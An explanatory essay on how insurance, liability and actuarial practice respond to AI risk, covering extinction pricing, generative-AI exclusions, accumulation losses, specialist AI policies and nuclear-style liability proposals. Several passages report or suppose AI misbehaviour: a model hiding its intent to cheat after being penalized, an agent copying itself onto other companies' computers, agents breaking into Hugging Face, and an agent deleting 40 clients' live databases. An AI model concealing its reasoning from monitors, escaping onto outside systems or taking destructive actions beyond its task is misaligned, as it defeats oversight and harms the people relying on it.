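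Suppose the risk of extinction from AGI is 1 percent, and half of that risk comes from failures that would also cause insurable disasters. If insurers' requirements made those failures a tenth less likely, the risk would fall to 0.95 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $5,000 to each American, or about $1.7 trillion in total. The inputs are invented, but the calculation shows how valuable insurers' requirements could be even if they reduced the risk of extinction only slightly.

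It is unclear how strong the connection really is. Trout (2024) warned in an earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, that events correlated with uninsurable risks might be hard to find. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect precautions that work on today's models to fail against the first system able to kill everyone. Some precautions could also backfire. When OpenAI's researchers penalized a model for thinking openly about cheating, it mostly kept cheating and hid its intent. An insurer that rewarded developers for fewer reported incidents could encourage similar concealment on a larger scale, and people would lose some of the warning shots that Carlsmith counts on.

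The argument is therefore fairly convincing for containment, security and the detection of hidden goals, but weak for most of what an insurer would ask of a shop with a chatbot. It also gives the public more reason to want insurers involved than it gives insurers to care about extinction. In the example, the insurers would save money on ordinary claims, but nobody would pay them for the $1.7 trillion.

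### Losses long before extinction

Accumulation risk gives insurers a more selfish reason to pay attention. In *The coverage gap*, aicentral cites Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. They can't price a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. If a defect cost each of 2,000 policyholders $1 million, the total would be $2 billion, although no single claim would look unusual.

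Shared models are only one way for this to happen. Trout and colleagues point out that three cloud companies provide about 60 percent of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on, so an outage at one could stop agents built on many different models. A malicious instruction could spread from agent to agent. Agents from different companies could also set one another off, much as trading programs have caused sudden crashes in financial markets. A court ruling could suddenly make thousands of companies liable for something that had seemed safe. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five mechanisms by which AI could cause accumulated losses across different kinds of insurance.

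There are also reasons to expect smaller losses. Each big provider runs several families of models that tend to fail in different ways, and most companies that build AI applications keep a backup from another provider. Developers also replace their software often, which gives a hidden flaw less time to spread. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could affect nearly all models, but none has caused a major loss.

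Insurers may have promised to pay for many of these events without meaning to. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent coverage. In one survey they cite, nearly half the underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five reported having a mature way to govern autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people about slightly different things, but they suggest some underwriters are too relaxed about their customers' AI risk.

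Some industry figures, however, consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, given who employs the lead author. AI claims are also still small. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) reports that AI would not rank among the 20 largest causes of loss in a review of current claims data by the insurer Allianz Commercial, and that the cases Allianz is tracking might cost the whole industry about $100 million.

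Allianz argues that the true exposure is larger because insurers often record AI losses under older headings such as cyber or product liability. That would explain some of the gap. But a low number of claims is weak evidence about accumulation risk in any case, since the insurer in the dry valley also had no claims in 99 years out of 100.

### Investments and pensions

Insurers invest their premiums until claims come due, so a disaster can both increase their claims and reduce the value of their investments. An insurer with $10 billion in investments and $8 billion in expected claims has a surplus of $2 billion. It can survive an AI disaster that adds $1 billion in claims, but if its investments also fall by 10 percent, its entire surplus is gone.

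Such a fall is plausible because a few AI-related companies account for roughly three quarters of the American stock market's returns since ChatGPT appeared, as Trout and colleagues note. They also point to the September 11 attacks, which cost the United States about $150 billion in today's money. About $56 billion of that was for lives and property, and most of the rest came from frightened people changing their behavior. An AI disaster that frightened investors could therefore hurt an insurer that had never covered an AI company, though less if the insurer held mostly government bonds.

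This is a good reason to watch AI closely, but it has little to do with loss of control, because share prices could fall just as far if AI turned out to be safe but disappointing.

Life insurers and pension providers make promises that last for decades. Someone who is 25 today may draw a pension in the 2090s. If Hubinger's 10 percent risk over ten years continued at a constant rate, about 1.05 percent a year, humanity would have only a 66 percent chance of still existing in 40 years. But a pension provider can't set aside a third less money for that reason. If humanity survives, surviving pensioners will expect to be paid in full, and if it doesn't, the money saved by setting aside less won't help anyone.

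Extinction would cancel a pension provider's debts. The provider might lose far more money if superintelligence cured aging, because it would have to pay pensions for centuries. Its long-term obligations give it a financial reason to fear outcomes between these two, such as a collapse that leaves pensioners alive but makes its investments worthless, or an AI takeover after which nobody enforces contracts. Pensions could also become harder to sell, because a customer who believed in the 1.05 percent hazard would have good reason to save less for old age and spend more now.

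### Why more capital doesn't help

European Union rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a one-in-200-year loss, so that its chance of losing more than its capital over the next year is at most 0.5 percent.

A hazard of 1.05 percent a year means an event about once in 95 years, which is twice as likely as the loss that European insurers must be able to survive. Most estimates are lower. The safety leaders' median is 0.39 percent a year, and the superforecasters' estimate is about a hundredth of the European standard. An estimate of extinction risk exceeds that standard only if it is above about 5 percent over ten years, or above about 31 percent by 2100.

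The European rules don't require insurers to prepare for extinction, and such a requirement would be pointless. An insurer that just meets the standard has a 0.5 percent chance of ordinary ruin each year. If there is also a 1.05 percent chance of extinction, its total chance of not surviving the year is about 1.5 percent. Unlimited capital would remove the ordinary risk and leave 1.05 percent. Halving the risk of extinction, without adding any capital, would lower the total to 1.02 percent, which is slightly better.

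Insurers hold capital so that they can pay for losses after they happen, such as by rebuilding a house or compensating a family, and still be in business to pay next year's claims. None of this is possible after extinction, so money can help only if people spend it beforehand on making extinction less likely.

Insurers could, however, reasonably hold capital for survivable AI disasters. A one-in-200-year event has about a 2.5 percent chance of happening in any five-year period. LEAP's experts gave roughly a 15 percent chance that by 2031 AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in one event. Many events that killed 50 people would be cheap for insurers, but one that did $100 billion of damage probably would not be.

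The solvency rules also give insurers a reason to prevent such losses. As an insurer's capital runs low, regulators intervene increasingly in its business, and as a last resort they take control. Trout argues that this strengthens an insurer's motive to survive, because its managers could lose control of the company well before it ran out of money.

### What the actuaries discussed

Some actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurers' risks, have already considered extinction as a professional matter. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *General Insurance Spring Conference 2024* included an hour-long introduction to AI extinction risk on May 2. The speakers were Matthew Byrne, who headed the actuarial team at the British insurer NFU Mutual, and Hazel Davis, an actuary at another British insurer, Sabre.

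The slide deck *AI* (Byrne and Davis, 2024) treats extinction somewhat as an actuary would treat any unfamiliar risk. It divides the risk into branches according to whether AI or people take the lead and whether the disaster is deliberate, then does the same for climate change and a meteor strike. It also shows Metaculus forecasts that put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 60 percent if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2029 and 6 percent if it arrived between 2060 and 2099.

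The session is weak evidence about the industry. The speakers gave their own views, not their employers', and labeled their probabilities as illustrative. Their list of ways AI could cause extinction came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In their slides, they said nothing about capital or pricing and advised actuaries to focus on shorter-term risks in the meantime, such as malicious use and discrimination. The session shows that at least two actuaries and the organizers thought the subject worth an hour of their colleagues' time, but not that any insurer has changed a policy because of it.

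### Should an insurer ignore futures in which it doesn't exist?

An insurer's shareholders could reasonably argue that it should ignore extinction. If everyone dies, the company is worth nothing, whatever it charged and however much capital it held. Its decisions affect profits only in futures where it survives, so it should plan only for those futures.

Insurers are right to ignore extinction when they set prices and capital. A pension provider follows the same rule when it must save as if humanity will survive. But the rule doesn't cover decisions that change how likely extinction is. A person choosing a pension can ignore the possibility of dying tomorrow, since they won't need the money if they do, but they should still look before crossing the road because looking makes them less likely to die.

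Reducing extinction risk is worth very little to an insurer financially. For an insurer worth $50 billion, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points protects $500,000 of expected value. Lowering the chance of a $2 billion accumulation loss by one percentage point saves $20 million in expectation. An insurer that cares only about money should therefore spend nearly all its effort on disasters it would survive. Its owners and employees have much stronger reasons to care about extinction, but those reasons aren't specific to insurance.

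Ignoring extinction also distorts the price of insurance. Suppose one AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in insured damage. Another has a 0.5 percent chance of causing the same damage and a 0.5 percent chance of killing everyone. The expected claims are $10 million for the first system and $5 million for the second, so the system that might end humanity is cheaper to insure.

Trout (2024) calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem, and adds that governments are judgment-proof against extinction too. If the risks of insurable losses and of extinction usually rise and fall together, as the argument from shared causes assumes, premiums will still be higher for the more dangerous systems. Where they don't, premiums would reflect the risk of extinction only if an insurer charged extra for a loss it will never pay, and a competitor that left out the charge could take its customers.

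## What have insurers done about AI risk so far?

Many insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies, while a few have started selling policies that specifically cover them. Both responses are mainly about lawsuits, faulty software and fraud. When the insurer AIG asked the Illinois regulator to approve AI exclusions, it called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" that would probably lead to more claims over time (aicentral), which an insurer can believe without having any view about superintelligence.

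AI-related lawsuits rose almost elevenfold from 2021 to 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal (2026). Patent and copyright disputes made up 23 percent of the cases, and privacy violations and similar personal harms another 10 percent. In one case, a Minnesota solar company is seeking more than $110 million from Google over a Google AI search summary that described a nonexistent state lawsuit against the company.

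### Verisk's exclusions

Verisk writes the standard policy wording that most American commercial insurers use. In July 2025 it published optional exclusions for generative AI, which is AI that produces content such as text, images and code. Insurers can attach these forms to their policies:

| Form | Policy it changes | AI-related claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
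| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

General liability insurance covers businesses if they hurt someone or damage someone's property. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some privacy violations. If a hardware store's chatbot gave a customer dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products and the customer was hurt, CG 40 47 would exclude the claim from the store's policy, but CG 40 48 would not. If the chatbot instead invented a fraud conviction for a rival store, either form would exclude the claim. CG 35 08 could affect a builder whose AI-assisted roof design failed after the job was finished.

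Bloomberg Law explains that an exclusion for losses "arising out of" AI may apply even when the connection to AI is only incidental. A contractor who used AI for only one estimate could lose cover for a later claim if that estimate contributed to it.

The insurer W. R. Berkley went much further with a proposed exclusion for policies that protect executives, professionals and people who manage benefit plans. It would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including claims that a customer failed to notice that someone else's material came from AI.

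Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, argues that exclusions keep insurance available, because an underwriter who can't exclude a risk may refuse to insure the business at all. The broker Marsh disagrees. In a letter to leading insurers, the head of its brokerage called AI exclusions a "backward step" that would cause more disputes, according to the Hindustan Times. Marsh will advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs imposes such exclusions.

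### How many exclusions are in use?

The most widely quoted figure for generative AI exclusions, 2,369, comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace that searched state filings up to July 31, 2026. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the search found 4,078 records of these exclusions, of which 2,369 were in force. They came from Washington, D.C., and every state except Minnesota. Bloomberg Law describes the 2,369 as exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies. But Rosanes's account suggests that insurers had filed many more, and that the records include other kinds of policy, such as professional liability.

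These are counts of filings, and a filed exclusion may never appear in a policy. American states regulate insurance separately, so an insurer usually has to file new wording in each state before using it. A group with five subsidiaries that filed in 49 states could create 245 records without changing any customer's policy. Once a filing is in force, the insurer still decides which policies to add the exclusion to, and customers can negotiate or go to a competitor.

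AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. It also adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, so its name on a filing is weak evidence of its intentions. In July 2026, Lam did not know how many insurers were using the forms he had helped write. The count could also be too low, because it leaves out specialist insurers that operate outside the ordinary state filing system.

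*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers are already regulating AI "by withdrawal". It reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. Approval gives insurers the option to exclude AI, but CSIS accepts that today's business policies generally do cover it, so most of the withdrawal hasn't happened yet. Policy renewals over the next year or so should show whether it will.

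### The silent cyber precedent

Insurers went through something similar with cyberattacks. Older policies often didn't mention them, so insurers sometimes found they had covered them by accident, a problem they called "silent cyber". It became hard to ignore after NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that spread to companies around the world. Leung and colleagues recount that Lloyd's then required its property reinsurance business to explicitly include or exclude cyber losses by 2020.

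Insurers also developed separate cyber policies, so businesses could buy back much of the cover they had lost. CSIS estimates that this market took about 20 years to mature. Fenwick, a law firm, thinks AI is following a similar path more quickly, and warns that insurers may narrow cover by revising definitions and application questions in ways that customers hardly notice.

The comparison with cyber risk is useful but imperfect. Businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when Verisk's standard liability policies began to exclude cyber risk, but Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI policy for contractors among insurers in the ordinary state system. AI is also harder to separate from the rest of a business. If a lawyer cites a court case that a chatbot invented, the cause could be bad software or careless legal work, and different policies cover each.

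Cyber insurers never developed a good way to check what customers said about their own security, according to CSIS. They became better at pricing the risk than at reducing it. Checking what customers say is also difficult with AI, since insurers often can't see which models a customer uses or whether the safeguards it promised exist.

### Policies that cover AI

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Its aiSure policy, on sale since 2018, backs a promise that an AI company makes to its customers. For example, a company might promise that its software catches 95 percent of fraudulent payments. If the rate fell to 85 percent, the company would owe its customers compensation, and Munich Re would cover that compensation up to an agreed limit. The policy works best for narrow tasks with results that everyone can measure.

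Most other specialized AI policies come from small firms that design and sell the cover while larger insurers take on the risk. Several of these firms rely on insurers at Lloyd's. Armilla launched its policy in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million the following January. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million and links its cover to an audit of the customer's AI. Testudo began insuring customers in January 2026. Other insurers have added AI cover to existing policies. Coalition pays for help responding to deepfakes, and CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

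A $50 million limit would pay for many chatbot mistakes but is small for a frontier developer. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, 30 times that limit, in a single settlement, and OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total.

AI policies can also exclude the systems that worry people most. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that don't cover "black-box" systems whose behavior the customer can't explain. Nobody can fully explain the behavior of a large language model, so an insurer that read this exclusion strictly could refuse most claims involving modern AI.

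### The matrix of threats and products

Leung and colleagues mapped this market as of May 2026. They compared 55 threats, including invented answers, deepfake fraud and rogue agents, with 26 products: 14 AI policies or additions, six older kinds of policy and six exclusions. Three people independently judged each of the 1,430 combinations.

In 969 combinations, the product was unrelated to the threat or the insurers' position was unclear. The other 461 consisted of 243 with explicit coverage, 127 with silent coverage and 91 with an exclusion.

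Leung and colleagues coded public statements rather than contracts or paid claims, so their results don't show that insurers will pay for about half of all AI losses. They counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, and therefore regard their total for explicit cover as an upper limit. The matrix also gives every product equal weight, however many businesses hold it. More than half of the products are on the list because they cover AI, whereas most of the AI risk that insurers carry is silent, meaning that it falls under policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude it.

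The matrix could also understate exclusions. Verisk's forms account for only three of the 91 because Leung and colleagues counted only the threats that the published wording clearly names. A court that read "arising out of" broadly could apply the forms to many more threats.

A companion study compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products explicitly covered model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes, but the study found no recorded incidents of it. Only three explicitly covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. The incident counts don't measure insurance claims, and they may miss drift because a slow decline in accuracy rarely makes the news. Still, the mismatch suggests that insurers prefer risks they can measure, even if other risks cause more problems.

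None of the products covers the combined losses when one widely used model fails at many companies. The list of threats doesn't include extinction, which no policy could usefully cover.

### One loss under different policies

Suppose a small IT company uses an AI agent to maintain its clients' servers. An employee tells the agent to free up storage space, and overnight it deletes live databases belonging to 40 clients. Each client loses $250,000 to downtime and repairs, which comes to $10 million. One client also runs a refrigerated warehouse, where the cooling stops and $1 million of food spoils. The IT company now owes $11 million. It has $3 million in assets, a general liability policy with a limit of $2 million and a professional liability policy with a limit of $5 million.

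If neither policy mentions AI, both might pay. The general liability insurer would probably cover the food, which is physical property, but not the databases, because these policies usually don't count data as property. The professional liability insurer might pay its full $5 million toward the downtime. It could also refuse. The National Law Review points out that insurers may argue that relying on AI is not an exercise of professional judgment. A cyber policy that requires unauthorized access might not help, because the company gave the agent access.

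CG 40 47 would exclude the claim for the food if the agent counts as generative AI, but CG 40 48 would not. Neither form would affect the professional liability policy, though an exclusion as broad as Berkley's would. An AI policy with a $10 million limit could cover nearly all of the $11 million loss. But if that policy covered only the model the company had declared, and the company had switched to a newer one the month before, the insurer could refuse to pay anything.

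| The company's insurance | Insurers pay | The company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Silent coverage, and both insurers accept the claims | $6 million | $5 million |
| CG 40 47 on the general liability policy | $5 million | $6 million |
| CG 40 47, and a broad exclusion on the professional policy | Nothing | $11 million |
| Both exclusions, plus an AI policy that covers the agent | $10 million | $1 million |
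| Both exclusions, plus an AI policy for the wrong model | Nothing | $11 million |

If insurers paid nothing, the company could pay its clients only about 27 cents on the dollar. The clients would bear the rest of the loss, even though they may never have known that an AI agent was maintaining their servers.

Now suppose the fault was in the model itself, and 500 IT companies had the same accident. An insurer that had sold each of them a $10 million AI policy could owe $5 billion. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to respond to this accumulation risk by capping their total losses from one AI provider's failure, or by excluding such failures from coverage.

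### Who is worried, and about what?

Many of the people who warn about missing AI cover also sell it. Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee who has described gaps in the insurance available to AI companies, co-founded AIUC. Testudo's chief executive says that the cover the biggest developers want doesn't exist, and CSIS credits Testudo with the data showing the elevenfold rise in lawsuits. Trades Coverage, which counted the exclusions, also sells insurance. These commercial interests help explain why some industry figures told PYMNTS that the warnings were overblown and partly a sales campaign.

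The filings are public, so anyone can repeat the count. Insurers that specialize in AI also warn that the biggest developers face potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, but that estimate is much harder to check. Commercial interests affect the other side too, since Marsh earns money arranging the insurance that exclusions would make less useful. Leung and colleagues, who declare no financial interest in the insurers they studied, also consider accumulation a serious problem.

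Mike McGavick, who used to run the insurer XL Group, wants the industry to take on more cyber and AI risk. Carrier Management reports that he told a meeting of actuaries that insurers should look for the parts they can handle, because "we don't run from the fire". He also warned that an insurer that carelessly offered high coverage limits would soon be bankrupt.

The *Future Risks Report* (2026) from the French insurer AXA gives some idea of what people in the industry fear. For the report, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions and 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries. For the first time, the experts ranked AI and big data as the top emerging risk, above climate change. Among the public, AI rose from seventh place to second, behind climate change.

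L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années* (2026) reports that 89 percent of the experts on AXA's panel work for the company. AXA also changed both the panel and the list of risks in 2026, which could explain part of AI's rise from fourth place in 2025.

The experts who chose AI mostly gave reasons that have little to do with extinction. According to Infobae (2026), 34 percent cited human rights, bias and misuse of data, and 28 percent cited jobs. The difficulty of explaining an AI system's decisions came third. According to Insurance Journal (2023), the main worry about AI in 2023, when it ranked only fourth, was a threat to humanity's existence, and 64 percent of the experts wanted a pause in AI research.

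So AI seems to have risen to the top of AXA's list while its experts became less preoccupied with extinction. This reading is tentative because AXA may have changed the answer options. Risk & Insurance's *The Fragmentation Factor* reports that the most common concern in 2025 was advanced AI "threatening human interests and violating human rights", a phrase that could describe anything from a biased hiring tool to an AI takeover. Ipsos also finished collecting the 2026 answers on June 24, about four weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

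## Could insurance and liability make AI developers safer?

Excluding AI losses from a policy protects the insurer but doesn't make any AI system safer. Some researchers want insurers to act more like private regulators by inspecting AI developers, charging careless ones more and refusing to cover the worst. This requires liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes, because a developer that nobody can sue has little reason to buy insurance. According to comments that the Institute for Law & AI published in 2025 on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the cost of their risks.

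Extinction is the hardest case for liability because nobody would be left to sue. Proposals to address it therefore would make developers pay earlier, either after a smaller accident or before any accident.

### Moral hazard against monitoring

Trout's 2025 article models two opposing effects of insurance on a company's level of care, which may be too low to begin with. Moral hazard lowers it, while the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions raise it. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

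Suppose a developer without insurance would spend $100 million a year on precautions, although $200 million would be best for society. Once insured, it would spend only $70 million if its insurer demanded nothing. If the insurer's demands raise spending to $130 million, insurance has helped. If they raise it to only $90 million, insurance has done harm, even though the demands added $20 million of precautions.

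The studies Trout cites suggest that insurance sometimes reduces risk and sometimes increases it. One found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful, but another found that drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer. Pollution insurance seems to reduce rare, serious accidents such as leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes increases small, frequent emissions. Insurers also work harder on a few large policies than on many small ones, which is encouraging for AI because there are only a few frontier developers.

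Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC, although other organizations funded this research. He and AIUC's founders, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, also make the case for insurance in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Dattani sits on the board of METR, and Kvist on the board of the Center for AI Safety. In his own article, Trout sees little reason to make companies buy the sort of small policy that AIUC sells, despite his commercial interest. He wants the government to require a very different kind.

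### Can developers pay for a $20 billion disaster?

Trout tested whether AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that private insurers could cover. In mid-2025, he thought Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company could easily do so, but many startups would go bankrupt. Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion by investors, was a doubtful case.

Those figures are out of date. In November 2026, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares, and its stock market value reached about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A $20 billion bill would be about a quarter of what it raised. Anthropic could still have trouble paying after a disaster, since its share price would probably fall and it has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. But while it might have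 been judgment-proof at $20 billion a year earlier, it probably isn't now.

This strengthens Trout's conclusion that developers' inability to pay is not the main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He worries more about competition and overconfidence. The company that builds the most powerful system first is likely to be one that underestimates the danger, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. An insured company has to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the danger instead of its own.

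More developers also mean more chances for a mistake. If ten well-meaning companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one releases it. An insurer that covers all ten could apply the same test to each.

### Weil's damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts make AI developers pay punitive damages when an accident could have gone much worse. Developers would pay these on top of compensatory damages, which cover the harm victims suffered. For example, if an AI agent copied itself to other companies' computers and people stopped it before it caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the damage to the computers and for having risked the catastrophe.

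Weil explained the proposal in an interview, Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). The aim is for a developer deciding whether to release a model to expect to pay as much as the harm it can expect to cause. Suppose the release has a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people, and each life is worth $10 million. The expected harm is

0.000001 × 8 billion × $10 million = $80 billion

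Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance of a near miss that leads to a lawsuit. The developer pays only if that happens, so the damages have to be ten times as large, or $800 billion.

Weil's example includes a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At the same price per life, that adds only $1 billion to the expected harm. Extinction accounts for most of the expected harm even when it is a hundred times less likely.

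The damages depend on how many near misses the developer can expect for each release:

| Expected near misses | Damages for each |
|---|---|
| 10 | $8 billion |
| 1 | $80 billion |
| 0.1 | $800 billion |
| 0.001 | $80 trillion |

The proposal could work well if near misses are common, because a large developer could pay $8 billion in damages and might be able to insure against them. But damages of $800 billion would be 40 times what private insurers could cover and nearly half of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. If a developer could pay only $100 billion before going bankrupt, a 10 percent chance of a lawsuit would have an expected cost of $10 billion, an eighth of the expected harm. The gap grows with the danger, because the developer would still pay at most $100 billion if the chance of extinction were one in 10,000 and the damages had to be $80 trillion.

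Weil recognizes that some damages are too large to collect. He would start with a low estimate of what a company can insure and let the company prove that it can insure more. According to Harvard College's announcement of a talk (2026), by February 2026 his framework also included insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Those requirements would help victims of smaller disasters, but no insurer could provide $800 billion.

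### What would a jury have to prove?

A plaintiff would also have to persuade a jury that the chance of extinction was one in a million. The damages would fall to $80 billion if the jury decided on one in ten million, and rise to $8 trillion if it decided on one in 100,000. Each side could find experts to support its estimate.

Weil points out that the jury would answer a narrower question than experts do in surveys. It would decide how much risk the developer should have seen in this particular system at the time of release, and the way the system failed would be evidence. He also thinks juries could be quite inaccurate without undermining the incentive, as long as their errors averaged out.

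Even if jury errors average out, they can lower the average penalty when large awards would bankrupt the company. Suppose half of juries would award $80 billion and the other half $1,520 billion, for an average of $800 billion. A company that can pay at most $500 billion would pay the smaller award in full but only about a third of the larger one, so it would pay $290 billion on average.

American law would have to change too. Weil says that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits their size relative to compensatory damages. If the near miss did $100 million of harm, an $800 billion award would be 8,000 times the compensatory damages. Trout objects in a 2024 paper on uninsurable risks that the signal to developers would be so unclear that they might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

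A developer might also learn to prevent near misses without preventing the catastrophe. For example, it could train a model not to attempt small thefts that people would notice, but the model might still attempt a large one. Weil acknowledges this problem in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes awarding the highest damages when preventing the small accident would also have made the large one less likely.

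Elsewhere, Weil concedes that liability probably won't deter developers enough if smaller accidents are unlikely to come before the catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares think such accidents are unlikely. The proposal is more promising in Carlsmith's picture, where warning shots are fairly common.

Liability's main advantage is that the government doesn't have to know which precautions work. A developer that feared an $800 billion judgment might wait six months for better ways to inspect its model, even if no regulator had thought to require them. For this reason Weil wants any new safety rules to leave people's right to sue intact.

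### The three layers of nuclear liability

American nuclear power offers the closest precedent for insuring a new technology that could cause enormous damage. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and insurers were reluctant to provide it. In 1957, Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act. The system that grew out of it has three layers:

1. Each reactor operator buys a private policy. Because no insurer wanted the whole risk, insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to provide it.
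2. If the damage is greater than the policy covers, reactor operators across the country share the excess up to a limit. Congress added this layer in 1975. Operators pay for it only after an accident.
3. The government stands behind both. It originally promised to cover losses above the private insurance, for a fee, but phased that promise out as operators took on more of the risk. The law now caps what the industry owes, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further damage.

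Suppose an accident does $12 billion of damage, the operator's policy covers $1 billion and 100 operators each owe up to $100 million. The policy pays the first $1 billion and the operators pay the next $10 billion. Congress has to decide who pays the last $1 billion. (These amounts are invented.)

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes similar rules for frontier AI developers, covering events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Liability would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. It would also be exclusive, so victims would sue the developer and not the bank or hospital that used its model. Without exclusive liability, several insurers might have to set aside money for the same loss.

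Strict liability also gives insurers better incentives than negligence law does. Under negligence law, courts tend to compare a company's behavior with the usual practice in its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry could save money by keeping safety standards low. Under strict liability, developers must pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were negligent, so the insurer saves money only by preventing accidents or making them less severe.

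Trout would cap developers' liability to keep premiums affordable. He thinks a cap much higher than about $200 billion would mainly lead companies to build less AI rather than build it more carefully. But someone worried about extinction might see building less AI as a benefit.

### What operators did after Three Mile Island

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other operators realized that one careless company could ruin the whole industry's reputation. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and later a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers.

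The mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, insures only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. The institute relies mostly on peer pressure, but it once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by sharing its ignored warnings with the company's board and the federal regulator.

This is good evidence that competitors can police one another, but weaker evidence that insurance made them do so. When the reactor melted down, the operators already had insurance from the private pool and had been liable for one another's largest losses since 1975. Trout notes that they formed an effective body only after a major accident, once they were paying premiums in advance. The institute also had the backing of a federal regulator that could revoke a plant's license.

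AI developers could copy the arrangement before they have an accident like Three Mile Island, rather than wait for one to persuade them, because humanity might not survive a serious AI accident.

### Compulsory cover through a mutual

In the 2025 article, Trout proposes a law to make them act sooner. It would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and require each to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specific catastrophes, including ones that ordinary policies exclude, such as biological attacks and critical infrastructure failures. The insurer would need a strong financial rating and could not be a captive, meaning a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

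Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for 6 to 10 percent of the limit a year. He expects nobody would offer more than $500 million. The law would therefore push developers to form a mutual. If they failed to agree on one, the government could make insurers form a pool, as they did for nuclear power, and the pool would charge more.

The mutual could then inspect every member with engineers on loan from the others, and refuse to cover any member that ignored its findings. It could also pay for safety research that benefits all of them, which a single developer has little reason to fund. Liability alone doesn't solve that problem, as one of its strongest supporters concedes on the Institute for Law & AI's blog. Each member would also have a financial reason to report a reckless rival, because it would share the cost of the rival's accident.

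The premium would hardly matter to the largest developers. At a rate of 10 percent, $2 billion of cover costs $200 million a year, which is about what Anthropic takes in each day. The mutual's power would come from its ability to refuse cover, because a developer without insurance would be breaking the law.

One weakness is that the customers would own the insurer, so if all the developers underestimate the danger, their mutual may too. Trout hopes that the rating requirement would stop it from charging too little, but rating agencies have no record of AI catastrophes to work from either. Five or six members are also a very small pool, and a flaw in a technique they all use could lead to several claims at once.

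The limit creates another problem, because an insurer that owes at most $2 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster does $2 billion of damage or kills everyone. It has a good reason to prevent large accidents, but no additional financial reason to prevent the worst ones. The mutual would reduce the risk of extinction only if the precautions it demanded for smaller disasters also worked against larger ones.

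Trout thinks a broader law would be worse. If thousands of businesses had to carry $100 million of cover for everyday AI mistakes, insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait for claims data before working out what to charge. The biggest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own.

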